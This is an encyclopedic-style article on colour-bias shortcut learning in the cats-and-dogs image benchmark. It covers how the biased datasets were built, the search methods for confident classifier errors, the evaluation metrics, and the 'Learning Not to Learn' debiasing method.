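# Colour Bias in the Cats and Dogs Image Benchmark and Related Shortcut Datasets

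## What a colour shortcut is and how a dataset can reveal one

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model gets the right answers in training by relying on something other than what its developers meant it to learn. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that sort photographs into categories. A neural network is given thousands of labelled photographs, the training set, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its weights until its outputs match the labels. The network can learn any rule that produces the right labels, including one the developer did not intend. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible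 on the scan, and could then predict pneumonia largely from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

The cats and dogs benchmark is designed to produce this kind of failure. Researchers choose training images from ordinary pet photographs so that fur colour predicts species, most often with light dogs and dark cats. Then they test the network on animals that break the pattern. Several groups have built versions of this test since 2016, and others have built related tests that use coloured digits, backgrounds and other cues.

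### Two rules that fit the same photographs

Pet photographs can show bright dogs, dark dogs, bright cats or dark cats. A training set might contain only bright dogs and dark cats.

| | Bright fur | Dark fur |
|---|---|---|
| **Dog** | in the training set | missing |
| **Cat** | missing | in the training set |

"Colour" in this literature mostly means how light or dark the fur is. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) built the bright-and-dark version of the benchmark that later work adopted. They sorted the animals by hand into bright, dark and other, with no separate category for ginger or grey.

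Two rules now fit every training image. One labels animals by species, and the other labels bright animals *dog* and dark animals *cat*. The labels therefore don't determine whether "dog" means a species or a shade. More photographs of bright dogs and dark cats would not help, because the rules disagree only about dark dogs and bright cats, which are missing from the training set. Kim and colleagues call the learning problem ill-posed because many boundaries between the classes separate the training images perfectly. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, call such a training set "diagonal", after the position of the filled cells in the table.

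Testing on new photographs of the same two kinds does not reveal the shortcut either. For example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it fell to random guessing when they controlled for position, because it had learned position and not shape.

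Much of the vocabulary researchers now use for shortcuts comes from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020). The *target attribute* is what the classifier should recognise, here species. The *bias attribute* is the misleading property correlated with it in the training data, here fur colour. An image is *bias-aligned* if a rule based on the bias attribute classifies it correctly, and *bias-conflicting* if the rule misclassifies it. In the example, bright dogs and dark cats are bias-aligned, while dark dogs and bright cats are bias-conflicting. These terms are relative to the training set, so they would swap if the classifier were trained on dark dogs and bright cats instead.

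A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general, and that a model uses in place of the intended feature. Fur colour that predicts the label in a training set is therefore a shortcut only if the network relies on it, and some networks may not. Usage varies. Geirhos and colleagues apply the word to the decision rule rather than the cue, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no single formal definition.

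The *conflict ratio* is the share of training images that are bias-conflicting. At 0%, the cue matches the label in every image. The scale is easy to read backwards because a lower ratio means a more misleading dataset. The terminology adds to the confusion, since *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) calls the same quantity the "bias-ratio".

### How much the fur tells about the species

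Kim and colleagues put the requirement for a dataset of this kind into one line:

I(colour; label) in training ≫ I(colour; label) in testing ≈ 0

The letter I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a hidden photograph comes at random from a set that is half dogs and half cats, one yes-or-no answer would tell you the species, so your uncertainty is one bit. The mutual information between colour and species is how much of that bit disappears, on average, when you learn whether the fur is bright.

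In the simplest case dogs and cats are equally common and the conflict ratio r is the same for both. Knowing the colour then leaves you wrong with probability r if you bet on the usual species, and the uncertainty that remains is

H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂ (1 − r)

so that the mutual information is 1 − H(r). For a conflict ratio of 1% the two terms are 0.01 × 6.64 and 0.99 × 0.0145, which add up to about 0.08 bits.

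| Conflict ratio | Uncertainty left after seeing the colour | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 50% (colour and species independent) | 1 bit | 0 bits |

If the training set contains even one dark dog, only the species rule fits every image. But at a conflict ratio of 1%, a network that follows colour already gets 99% of its training images right. Ordinary training minimises average error, and learning to tell the species apart would add only one percentage point of accuracy.

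Kim and colleagues tested on the original competition's test photographs, which they describe as free of colour bias, but their counts for the training photographs suggest a slight one. They found 10,047 bright dogs and dark cats against 6,738 dark dogs and bright cats, so the rule "bright means dog" would be right on about 60% of the animals they could sort. With balanced classes, that is roughly 0.03 bits of mutual information between colour and species. If the test photographs have a similar mix, it is fair to call the mutual information in testing "approximately zero", though a model that relied on colour would do a little better than chance.

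Mutual information can also reveal an unknown cue. In *BiasEdit*, Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model (a network that describes images in words) to list keywords for every training picture. For each class they kept the keywords that made the class more likely, then chose the one with the highest mutual information. They needed the second step because a rare keyword can pass the first by chance. If "snow" occurs in only one picture, it predicts that picture's class perfectly but gives almost no information about the rest. On the cats and dogs data, the procedure selected words for fur brightness.

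### What a colour-only classifier would score

A hypothetical colour-only classifier is a useful baseline. Trained on bright dogs and dark cats, it labels every bright animal a dog and every dark animal a cat. It is right on every aligned image and wrong on every conflicting one, so its accuracy on any training or test set is 100% minus the share of conflicting images in that set. For example, its training accuracy is 100% at a conflict ratio of 0%, 99% at 1% and 95% at 5%.

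| Imagined classifier | Aligned test images | Conflicting test images | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by species, no errors | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Goes by colour only | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Goes by colour, in reverse | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A colour-only classifier scores 50% on a balanced set because each bright dog can be paired with a bright cat. The classifier gives both the same label, so it gets exactly one right, and the same goes for the dark animals. Scimeca and colleagues prove more generally that if a model follows one cue perfectly, its accuracy on another cue, measured over all combinations of cue values, is one divided by the number of classes.

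In a test set of only conflicting images (the last row of the table), colour still predicts species perfectly, but with the association reversed, so the mutual information is again one bit. Strictly, then, only a balanced test set meets the formal condition. A conflict-only set still exposes the shortcut, because a model that learned "bright means dog" will get every image wrong, but a model that learned the opposite rule would score perfectly.

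Papers often use "unbiased" both for test sets that are half aligned and half conflicting and for test sets that contain only conflicting images. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024) uses the first kind for some datasets and the second for cats and dogs. A colour-only classifier would score 50% on the first kind and 0% on the second, so accuracies on the two are not directly comparable.

Real networks can score fairly close to a classifier that uses only colour. In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) trained a network to rely on colour as much as possible, to help correct a second network. With a conflict ratio of 1% in training, it scored 94.35% on test images with a similar mix and 13.42% on conflicting images. A colour-only classifier would score 99% and 0%. The network may have kept some knowledge of species or judged brightness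 imperfectly, but the two scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Why 50% on conflicting images can mean two things

With two classes, random guessing would score about 50%, so a conflict score well below that is enough to show that something in the images is misleading the model. Seo and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on cats and dogs at a conflict ratio of 0%. It scored 97.32% on aligned images and 20.03% on conflicting ones.

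A score near 50% is much harder to interpret, as two results from the same study show, both at a conflict ratio of 0%. Learning from Failure, the method of Nam and colleagues, gives extra weight to training images on which a deliberately biased network does poorly. On cats and dogs, it scored 54.43% on conflicting images, measured at the checkpoint (saved state of the network) that did best on those same images. Another method, DeNetDM, scored 49.13% on conflicting images in BFFHQ, a set of face photographs in which age is the target and gender the misleading cue. These scores are similar, but on aligned images Learning from Failure scored 59.75% and DeNetDM scored 99.07%.

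A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much a network relies on the cue. Suppose a network decides some share of images by the target, some by the cue, and guesses the rest, with half the guesses right. Aligned accuracy is then the target share plus the cue share plus half the guesses, while conflict accuracy is the target share plus half the guesses, so the gap between them equals the cue share. For Learning from Failure on cats and dogs, the gap is about 5 points, and the two scores fit a network that mostly guesses because it has lost the colour cue without learning much about species. For DeNetDM on the faces, the gap is about 50 points, which fits a network that goes by age on half the pictures and by gender on the other half. Real networks blend cues within a single image, so the gap is an index of reliance on the cue and not a literal count of images. The conflict score alone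 would not reveal this reliance.

The average of the two accuracies does not distinguish the colour-only classifier from the random guesser, since both average 50%. In *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) propose the harmonic mean instead, which is twice the product of the two accuracies divided by their sum. It gives the guesser 50% and the colour-only classifier 0%. They intended it for choosing settings and checkpoints on validation images held back from the training data. At a conflict ratio of 0%, the validation images include no conflicting ones, so the score cannot be computed.

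Having only two classes makes all this worse. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon et al., 2023), a benchmark of dogs on misleading backgrounds, uses four breeds so that fewer answers will be right by luck.

### The photographs, and bias that someone planted

The pictures come from Asirra, a Microsoft Research project that asked website visitors to tell cats from dogs to keep out automated programs. According to Microsoft's *Kaggle Cats and Dogs Dataset* page, a pet adoption site supplied more than three million photographs, which people at thousands of American animal shelters had already classified. Kaggle, a data-science competition platform, received a subset and opened its Dogs vs. Cats contest on 25 September 2013. It released 25,000 labelled photographs for training and 12,500 for testing, but withheld the test labels. Current copies differ slightly. The one in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card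 for Cats Vs. Dogs* leaves out corrupted files and has 23,410 images.

Lopez (2013), in *Kaggle Contest Aims to Separate Cats from Dogs*, reported that the organisers stressed the variety of backgrounds, angles, poses and lighting. That variety suits the later use of the images to study colour bias. The collection already held plenty of all four kinds of animal, so a researcher could plant a colour bias by leaving some out, without recolouring any.

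Researchers plant some biases in datasets and discover others in data collected for another purpose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) lists examples of the second kind, including skin-cancer images in which the type of camera or a tag on the picture correlates with the diagnosis. Researchers find such cues only afterwards, if at all, and there may be no record of which images contain them. When researchers plant a cue, they know what it is, can set the conflict ratio, and can label every test image as aligned or conflicting. The same design works outside photography. In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), robots train on instructions that always occur with a particular visual cue and are then tested with the pairs swapped.

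Planting a colour shortcut by selecting images gives only partial control. Keeping only the dark cats also keeps whatever else tends to go with dark cats in these photographs, perhaps certain breeds or a certain kind of exposure. A low score on conflicting images therefore shows that the network relied on fur brightness or on something correlated with it.

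## Black dogs and non-black cats: the 2016 experiment on confident errors

The earliest colour-biased version of the cats and dogs photographs came from research on how to find a classifier's mistakes when checking its answers is expensive. For *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) needed a classifier with a blind spot whose cause they knew, so they removed animals of certain colours from its training set. The paper was published at AAAI, a large AI conference, in February 2017, so later papers often give it that year.

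### Unknown unknowns

Many classifiers attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each answer. A *known unknown* is an error with a low score, and an *unknown unknown* is an error with a high one. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost took the terms from a remark by Donald Rumsfeld and applied them to classifiers in *Beat the Machine* (2011). Their main example was a program that screens web pages for hate speech.

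People usually look for errors by checking the answers with the lowest confidence scores, which by design misses the confident mistakes. Random checks don't help much either. Attenberg and colleagues put hate speech at less than 0.1% of web pages. If a program is right 95% of the time on each class, someone would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it passed as harmless.

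They therefore paid people up to 50 cents for each page that the program misclassified, with more money for more confident mistakes. The program misclassified about 27% of the submitted pages, compared with 9% of a conventional sample spread over the range of scores. The errors also seemed to have something in common, which suggested that the program was missing whole kinds of page.

Lakkaraju and colleagues wanted an algorithm to search for a classifier's confident errors, so that a person would only have to label the images it picked. They illustrated the problem with a hypothetical classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats. If it learns to rely on colour, it will label a white dog a cat with high confidence.

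### The dataset and the classifier

To turn this illustration into a dataset, Lakkaraju and colleagues split the 25,000 labelled Kaggle photographs into equal halves for training and testing. From the training half they kept only black dogs and cats that were not black, so the conflict ratio was 0%. Kim and colleagues later sorted the same photographs into bright and dark animals, using a procedure they described as similar. The 2016 description of the dataset doesn't explain how animals were classified as black.

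The main results are for a decision tree, whereas most later work used neural networks. An algorithm divided each photograph into superpixels, small patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike, and a list of ones and zeros recorded which patches were present. The tree classified each image by a sequence of yes-or-no questions about that list. Lakkaraju and colleagues also tried other models, including logistic regression on the images.

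They searched only for dogs mislabelled as cats. They made "cat" the *critical class*, meaning the answer for which a mistake is serious, and collected every test image that the tree labelled a cat with a confidence above 0.65. The unknown unknowns are the dogs in this collection. Black cats labelled as dogs are equally a result of the colour bias, but the search excluded them. The budget allowed a person to label 20% of the collection.

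### How the search works

The search works only if errors caused by a gap in the training data resemble each other and the features available to the search can capture the resemblance. Lakkaraju and colleagues note that otherwise no method could do better than searching blindly. A planted colour bias suits the method well because the missing animals share a visible property.

In the first stage the algorithm sorts the confident "cat" images into groups. Each candidate group has a short description, a combination of conditions such as "this patch is present and that one is absent". The algorithm scores the candidates on five things:

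- how similar the images in the group are to each other
- how different they are from other groups
- how close their confidence scores are
- how far those scores are from the scores in other groups
- how short the description is

Finding the best set of groups that covers every image is computationally intractable, so the algorithm builds a set greedily, repeatedly adding the group that covers the most uncovered images relative to its score (lower is better). If an image fits several groups, it goes to the one with the nearest centre.

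The second stage decides which group of images to label from next. Lakkaraju and colleagues treat this as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each group is one machine. Finding an error adds 1 to the score and each label subtracts 0.2, so a query scores 0.8 if the predicted cat is actually a dog and −0.2 if it is a cat.

The algorithm first draws one image from every group. After that it always draws from the group with the highest value of

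average payoff so far + √(2 log N / n)

where n is the number of queries already spent on the group and N is the total over all groups. The square root is large for groups that the search has hardly tried, so a group with one unlucky draw gets another chance.

Unlike a pull on a slot machine, each query removes an image from its group, so early results become a worse guide to the images that remain. The algorithm weights each old result, in the average and in both counts, by the number of images left in the group now divided by the number left when the result came in. If a group had 30 images left then and has 20 now, that result counts for two thirds.

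### What the search found

The groups are useful only if the errors are concentrated in a few of them. Lakkaraju and colleagues measured this by the entropy of the errors across groups, which is lower when the errors are more concentrated. On all four of their datasets, three of which were text, the entropy was 32 to 37% lower than with a random assignment that kept the number and sizes of the groups the same. That is roughly the drop from errors spread evenly over eight groups (3 bits) to errors spread evenly over four (2 bits). The entropy was also lower than with k-means, a standard clustering method.

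They evaluated the complete search by its *cumulative regret*, the total payoff of an ideal strategy that always draws from the best group, minus the payoff actually collected. On the images, their method had the lowest regret of those they tried. It did better than random picks, checking the least confident answers, and picking the images least like the training data, even though the last of these, unlike their method, needs access to the training set.

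Judging by their patches, three of the groups contained white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs, respectively. The algorithm drew few images from the white cats, which the tree had mostly labelled correctly, and many from the two groups of dogs. It drew heavily from the chihuahuas at first, then stopped because it had used them all.

A colour shortcut would produce this pattern, but three groups chosen as an illustration can't establish that there was one. Chihuahuas are also about the size of a cat and have upright ears, so a tree that ignored colour might still mistake them for cats.

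### No accuracy by colour

Lakkaraju and colleagues looked for errors but report only entropy and regret. They do not compare accuracy on black dogs with accuracy on other dogs, or accuracy on black cats with accuracy on other cats. Low regret means that the search did well relative to an ideal search of the same groups, so it does not show whether the classifier makes many errors or few.

The experiment also didn't include the same tree trained on animals of all colours for comparison. A decision tree that works from the presence of patches might mislabel many white dogs even if its training set had included many of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the error came from the missing animals.

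A colour-only classifier illustrates why finding errors is weak evidence here. Trained on this dataset, it would label every non-black animal a cat, and the search space would be all the non-black animals in the test set. If about half of these were dogs, someone picking images at random would find an error about half the time.

### Bansal and Weld's objection

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, objected that the search gets the same reward for every error. Nothing moves it away from a group that keeps producing errors, so it may return many copies of one mistake. Five nearly identical white chihuahuas count as much as five errors that show how far a blind spot extends. An error on a kind of image the classifier will rarely see also counts as much as an error on a common kind.

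Their remedy is to reward errors for how much of the data they help to explain:

utility = sum over all images x of confidence(x) × similarity(x, nearest error found)

The sum runs over the whole search space, and similarity falls exponentially with distance. Suppose the space consists of two clusters of 100 images each, all with confidence 0.9, and similarity is 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters. The first error found in one cluster adds 90 to the utility, a second error in the same cluster adds nothing, and an error in the other cluster adds another 90. Under the 2016 payoff, all three errors would add the same amount.

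Finding the best set of queries is again intractable, so Bansal and Weld's algorithm picks the image with the highest expected gain. It first estimates the chance of an error from the classifier's confidence, then updates that estimate for each cluster as labels come in.

Lakkaraju and colleagues had not released their code or data, so Bansal and Weld rebuilt the dataset, and their version differs from the original. They asked crowdworkers to rate how black each animal was from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as black. Then they removed the black cats and kept all the dogs.

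| | Lakkaraju and colleagues | Bansal and Weld |
|---|---|---|
| Black dogs in training | kept | kept |
| Non-black dogs in training | removed | kept |
| Black cats in training | removed | removed |
| Non-black cats in training | kept | kept |
| Errors the search looks for | dogs labelled "cat" | cats labelled "dog" |
| Main classifier | decision tree | convolutional neural network |

Colour is a weaker shortcut here. Every black animal in the rebuilt training set is a dog, but the others may be either species, so the network can't separate the classes by colour alone.

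On these images the new algorithm achieved on average 46% more utility than the bandit search, and 48% of the utility of a greedy search given every error in advance. The comparison favours the new method because, as Bansal and Weld acknowledge, the bandit search was not designed to maximise this utility. They also grouped the images with a version of k-means, which had concentrated the errors less than the 2016 grouping method did in the original experiments.

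The pictures support their objection more directly. Most of the first errors from the bandit search were mackerel tabbies (cats with narrow stripes) near a cage, while the new algorithm returned a more varied set. The planted gap was the absence of black cats, so the bandit search had settled on a weakness that nobody had planted.

### Errors that the confidence scores already predict

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, raised a problem that affects both methods. If the confidence scores are accurate, 35% of the answers with a score of 0.65 should be wrong, so finding errors at that rate reveals nothing new about the classifier.

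They proposed dividing the number of errors found by the number expected from the confidence scores. For 50 queries at a confidence of 0.8, the expected number is 10, so finding 20 gives a ratio of 2. On the rebuilt cats and dogs data, their search had a median ratio 1.2 times that of Bansal and Weld's method and 1.6 times that of the bandit search. They also found that checking the least confident images above the threshold scored higher on Bansal and Weld's utility than Bansal and Weld's algorithm did, which contradicts the 2018 results. They attribute this to the formula, which rewards errors near confident answers even if the errors themselves aren't confident.

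Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) ran a larger re-test in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*. They trained a network on the data without black cats and adjusted its confidence scores to match its real accuracy. They then ran each search 1,000 times with 50 queries, this time looking for dogs labelled "cat". The bandit search and Bansal and Weld's method both had ratios close to 1, meaning they found about as many errors as expected from the confidence scores.

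All the searches also spread their queries about equally widely, which Bennette and colleagues took as a sign that none was stuck on one group of similar errors. This only partly answers Bansal and Weld, because the measure covers all the images a search picked, including the correctly labelled ones, and uses distances between pixel values, which may not reflect well whether two cats look alike.

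Their own search looks for images whose label flips after a smaller change to the pixels than is usual for images of the same confidence. After 20 queries it had found about four times as many errors as expected from the confidence scores, and after 50 queries, more than twice as many. Most were dogs with light fur or on a light background. When a tool that marks the patches behind a prediction found any important ones, they were light-coloured. This is better evidence for a colour cue than the three groups of 2016, though it suggests that the network responded to light areas anywhere in the picture and not only to fur.

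Bennette and colleagues also report accuracy, but only overall. The network scored 81% both on validation images from the training set and on the test images, which included black cats. Black cats may be too small a share of the test set for errors on them to noticeably affect the average.

In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) also limited the number of human labels, but asked the annotator whether a text belonged to a given group of related errors. For one group of online comments, their method recognised members with 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels out of a possible 12,504.

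In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) try to explain errors that are already known. They use a network that predicts human-readable concepts and then derives the label from them, so they can group errors by the concepts involved. One of their tests uses cats photographed mostly indoors and dogs photographed mostly outdoors. For each of the two exceptions, outdoor cats and indoor dogs, they took the group of errors that matched it best. On average, about nine of the ten most typical images in that group showed that exception.

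## Bright dogs and dark cats: the 2019 dataset

Lakkaraju and colleagues did not report how often their classifier failed on animals of the missing colours. Kim and colleagues made two training sets with opposite colour patterns, so that each could serve as the conflicting test set for a network trained on the other. Their paper circulated in 2018 and appeared in 2019 at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. Later papers usually cite the 2019 date.

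### Sorting the photographs

From their hand-sorted photographs, Kim and colleagues made two training sets, which they named TB1 and TB2, for "train-biased".

| Set | Dogs | Cats | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TB1 | bright | dark | 10,047 |
| TB2 | dark | bright | 6,738 |
| Left out | other | other | 8,215 |
| Test set | all colours | all colours | 12,500 |

The conflict ratio is 0% in both training sets, and each serves as the *reversed set* for a network trained on the other.

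The "other" group contains animals such as dalmatians and white cats with dark brown stripes. It makes up a third of the labelled photographs, and Kim and colleagues dropped it as ambiguous. Without these animals, a network is more likely to learn the shortcut than it would be with most real collections. A network trained on dalmatians and striped cats would need more than overall brightness to classify them, but brightness is always enough in TB1 and TB2.

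The patterned animals do appear in the test set, because Kim and colleagues used all 12,500 of the competition's test photographs. For each network, they report a score on the reversed set, which covers only animals whose colour points clearly to the wrong species, and a score on the test set, which also covers animals whose colour points to the right species or to neither.

### Test labels from another network

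Kaggle had withheld the test labels, so Kim and colleagues trained an "oracle", a ResNet-18 (a widely used image network with 18 layers), on all 25,000 labelled photographs, including the patterned animals. They used its predictions as the test labels, assuming the task was simple enough for it to be accurate.

Other results on these photographs suggest how accurate the oracle might be. In *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2023), a ResNet-18 trained on about 20,000 of the photographs correctly labelled 97.86% of another 5,109. According to *Classification of optics-free images with deep neural networks* (2020), Pierre Sermanet won the Kaggle contest with an accuracy of 98.914%. If the oracle was about as accurate as these two classifiers, it mislabelled between 1.1% and 2.1% of the test set, or roughly 140 to 270 photographs.

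With only two classes, a wrong label makes a correct answer count as an error and an error count as correct. A reported score can therefore differ from the true one by at most the oracle's error rate. This hardly matters when comparing ordinary training with a debiasing method, where the gaps are several points wide, but it does matter when ranking the best methods. The top two scores for networks trained on TB1 are 96.38% and 95.94%, a difference of 55 photographs.

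The errors may also be biased, because the oracle's training data had more bright dogs and dark cats than dark dogs and bright cats. If the oracle learned this pattern even slightly, it would tend to mislabel dark dogs and bright cats, which would slightly favour networks that had learned the same rule from TB1. These errors do not affect the scores on the reversed sets, which use the competition's own labels and are the better evidence.

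### What ordinary training learned

Kim and colleagues started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on TB1 or TB2. Each figure is an average over five runs.

After ordinary training on TB1, the network scored 74.98% on TB2 and 92.54% on the test set. After ordinary training on TB2, it scored 66.45% on TB1 and 85.24% on the test set.

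A colour-only classifier would score 0% on a reversed set, so both networks had learned a good deal about species. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the pretrained weights. To illustrate the colour bias, they show a few test photographs where the networks gave the same answer for a cat and a dog of the same colour. These are extreme cases, since the network trained on TB1 classified three out of four animals in the reversed set correctly.

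The test-set scores are much better than the scores on the reversed sets, but probably only because the test set contains fewer conflicting images. If its mix of colours is the same as in the labelled photographs, 40% of it consists of bright dogs and dark cats, 27% of dark dogs and bright cats, and 33% of other animals. The network trained on TB1 misclassified 25% of the dark dogs and bright cats in TB2. The same error rate on 27% of the test set would account for 6.7 of the 7.5 points the network lost there. By this estimate, about nine tenths of its test errors were on conflicting animals, and it was right on about 99% of the rest of the test set, including the patterned animals, which it had never seen in training. The same calculation for the network trained on TB2 also puts about nine tenths of the errors on conflicting animals.

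### Why TB2 gave worse results than TB1

The network trained on TB2 did worse by 8.5 points on the reversed set and 7.3 points on the test set. No experiment isolated the cause, so the explanations below are inferences from the published numbers.

The mix of colours in the test set probably accounts for about half of the gap. For a network trained on TB2, the conflicting animals are bright dogs and dark cats, the most common kind. If they make up 40% of the test set instead of 27%, a network that relies on colour to the same degree will make more errors.

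The mix can't explain the gap on the reversed sets, which contain only conflicting animals. One possible explanation is the amount of training data, since TB1 is about 50% larger than TB2. Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) provide some indirect support for this in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*. They used the same sorted animals but cut every training set to 2,469 images, and ordinary training then gave almost the same accuracy for the two patterns, 62.7% with bright dogs and dark cats and 61.2% with the reverse. However, they also used random starting weights and a different test set, so training set size was not the only difference.

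The gap may also arise because the two reversed sets are not equally hard. The network trained on TB1 was tested on the animals in TB2, and the other network on those in TB1, so the difference in scores could come from either the test animals or the training. But when Kim and colleagues applied their debiasing method, the gap on the reversed sets shrank from 8.5 points to 3.0. If bright dogs and dark cats were harder to tell apart, most of the gap should have remained. It seems more likely that the network trained on TB2 relied more on colour, perhaps because it had fewer examples from which to learn anything else.

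### Why grayscale images helped only partly

To remove colour as a cue, Kim and colleagues converted the photographs to grayscale for both training and testing. Accuracy on the reversed set rose from 74.98% to 83.66% for the network trained on TB1, and from 66.45% to 71.92% for the one trained on TB2. Both networks still did much worse on the reversed set than a cats and dogs classifier normally does.

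Kim and colleagues trace this to having sorted the animals into bright and dark, since grayscale conversion removes hue but keeps brightness. A digital photograph stores a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255 for each pixel, and the simplest conversion replaces the three with their average. Cream fur with the values 240, 225 and 200 becomes a light grey of 222, while dark brown fur with the values 60, 40 and 30 becomes a dark grey of 43. The dog is still bright and the cat still dark, so the shortcut still classifies every training image correctly.

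The partial improvement suggests that hue had been helping the networks too. Cream and golden coats, for example, are light and yellowish, and a network could use both properties until the conversion to grayscale removed the hue. Grayscale works better on Kim and colleagues' coloured digits, where the cue is one of ten colours and brightness barely helps identify the digit.

In their conclusion, Kim and colleagues write that their method beat a grayscale model "trained with unbiased data". That description is fair for the digits, but the grayscale pet images used for training were still biased by brightness.

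### Training a network not to learn colour

The debiasing method in *Learning Not to Learn* adds a second goal to training. The network should classify the species correctly, and its internal features should contain as little information as possible about colour. Kim and colleagues divide the work among three parts:

- The feature extractor, f, consists of the lower layers of the ResNet-18 and turns an image into a set of numbers, its features.
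- The label predictor, g, consists of the top two blocks of layers and predicts the species from those features.
- The colour predictor, h, is a small extra network that tries to work out the colours of the image from the same features.

For an image x with species label y and colours b(x), the aim is to choose f and g so as to minimise

average of L(y, g(f(x))) + λ · I(b(X); f(X))

L is the cross-entropy loss, the usual penalty for wrong or unconfident predictions. I is the mutual information between the colours and the features, and λ is its weight, which Kim and colleagues set to 0.1. They penalise colour in the features rather than in the final answer because g receives only the features that f produces. If those features contain no colour, the training data are effectively unbiased for g.

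The mutual information is the uncertainty about the colours minus the uncertainty that remains once the features are known:

I(b(X); f(X)) = H(b(X)) − H(b(X) | f(X))

Training can't change the first term, which depends only on the photographs, so minimising the mutual information means maximising the remaining uncertainty.

To calculate it exactly, one would need the true probability of each colour given the features, which is intractable. Kim and colleagues use the predictions of h as a stand-in. This creates a conflict, as they point out. The stand-in is only accurate if h predicts colour as well as the features allow, while the purpose of the training is to make colour unpredictable. They resolve it by making the two networks opponents in a game over the quantity

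L_MI = average of [ Σ h(b | f(x)) · log h(b | f(x)) − μ · L(b(x), h(f(x))) ]

where the sum runs over the possible colours b and μ is 1. The colour predictor h tries to make L_MI large and the feature extractor f tries to make it small.

The sum inside the brackets is the entropy of the colour prediction with a minus sign. If h has eight colour levels to choose from and gives each a probability of one eighth, the entropy is 3 bits and the sum is −3. If it is certain of one level, the sum is 0. The feature extractor lowers L_MI by supplying features that leave h undecided. The other term is the colour predictor's error. Because it has a minus sign, h gains by reducing its error and f gains by increasing it. (In the formula in Kim and colleagues' supplement this term has a plus sign. Taken literally, that would train f to help h, so anyone reimplementing the method should follow the main paper.)

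Kim and colleagues combine this game with gradient reversal, which Ganin and colleagues developed for adapting networks to new kinds of data. A network learns by tracing its error backwards through the layers and adjusting each weight to reduce that error. The corrections for the colour error pass through h as usual, so h gets better at predicting colour. A gradient reversal layer between h and f then flips the sign of the corrections and reduces them to a tenth of their size, so the feature extractor changes in the direction that makes the colour prediction worse.

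Kim and colleagues describe three phases of training. At first the network quickly learns to classify by colour, because h is still so poor that its signal to f is almost random. Then h learns to predict the colours, and f starts to remove them from its features. At the end h predicts badly again, which they attribute to the features lacking colour information and not to h breaking down. The failure of h is only weak evidence that the colour is gone, since a new predictor trained on the finished features might still find some. Accuracy on the reversed sets is a better test.

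### Colour labels taken from pixels

Kim and colleagues trained the colour predictor h to predict coarse pixel values from each image, rather than their own sorting into bright and dark. To get these targets, they shrank each image by a factor of four and divided the range from 0 to 255 into eight equal levels. This requires no hand labelling, but a developer still has to know that colour is the misleading cue. If a cue can't be computed from the pixels, the method needs labels from elsewhere. In their experiments on faces, Kim and colleagues used the age and gender labels supplied with the dataset.

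Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification*, argue that the task was solvable only because of the pixel labels. In TB1, a single "bright" or "dark" label per image would be identical to the species label, so penalizing features that reveal brightness would also penalize those that reveal species. They call the problem "almost unsolvable" with such labels.

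Pixel labels are less closely tied to the species, probably because they describe the whole picture, including the carpet, the grass and the shading of the coat, which vary among dogs and among cats. A feature that responds to the shape of an ear is little help in predicting the colour of a particular patch of floor, so the network can keep it with little penalty. Pixel colour and species are still related, since fur fills much of many photographs, and Reimers and colleagues object that removing colour information from such data also removes information about the label.

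Park and colleagues avoided the problem in their own experiments by changing the dataset. They trained on five times as many black cats as white cats and five times as many white dogs as black dogs, so that one training image in six was bias-conflicting.

### How well the unlearning worked

Kim and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones, which they reimplemented. The confusion loss, from Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker, pushes a bias predictor's output towards equal probabilities for every answer. All scores are percentages.

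| Method | Trained on TB1, tested on TB2 | Trained on TB1, test set | Trained on TB2, tested on TB1 | Trained on TB2, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.98 | 92.54 | 66.45 | 85.24 |
| Grayscale images | 83.66 | 94.83 | 71.92 | 86.87 |
| Gradient reversal alone | 83.56 | 94.62 | 78.13 | 90.12 |
| Confusion loss | 85.25 | 95.17 | 78.12 | 90.38 |
| Confusion loss and gradient reversal | 89.37 | 95.82 | 86.10 | 92.91 |
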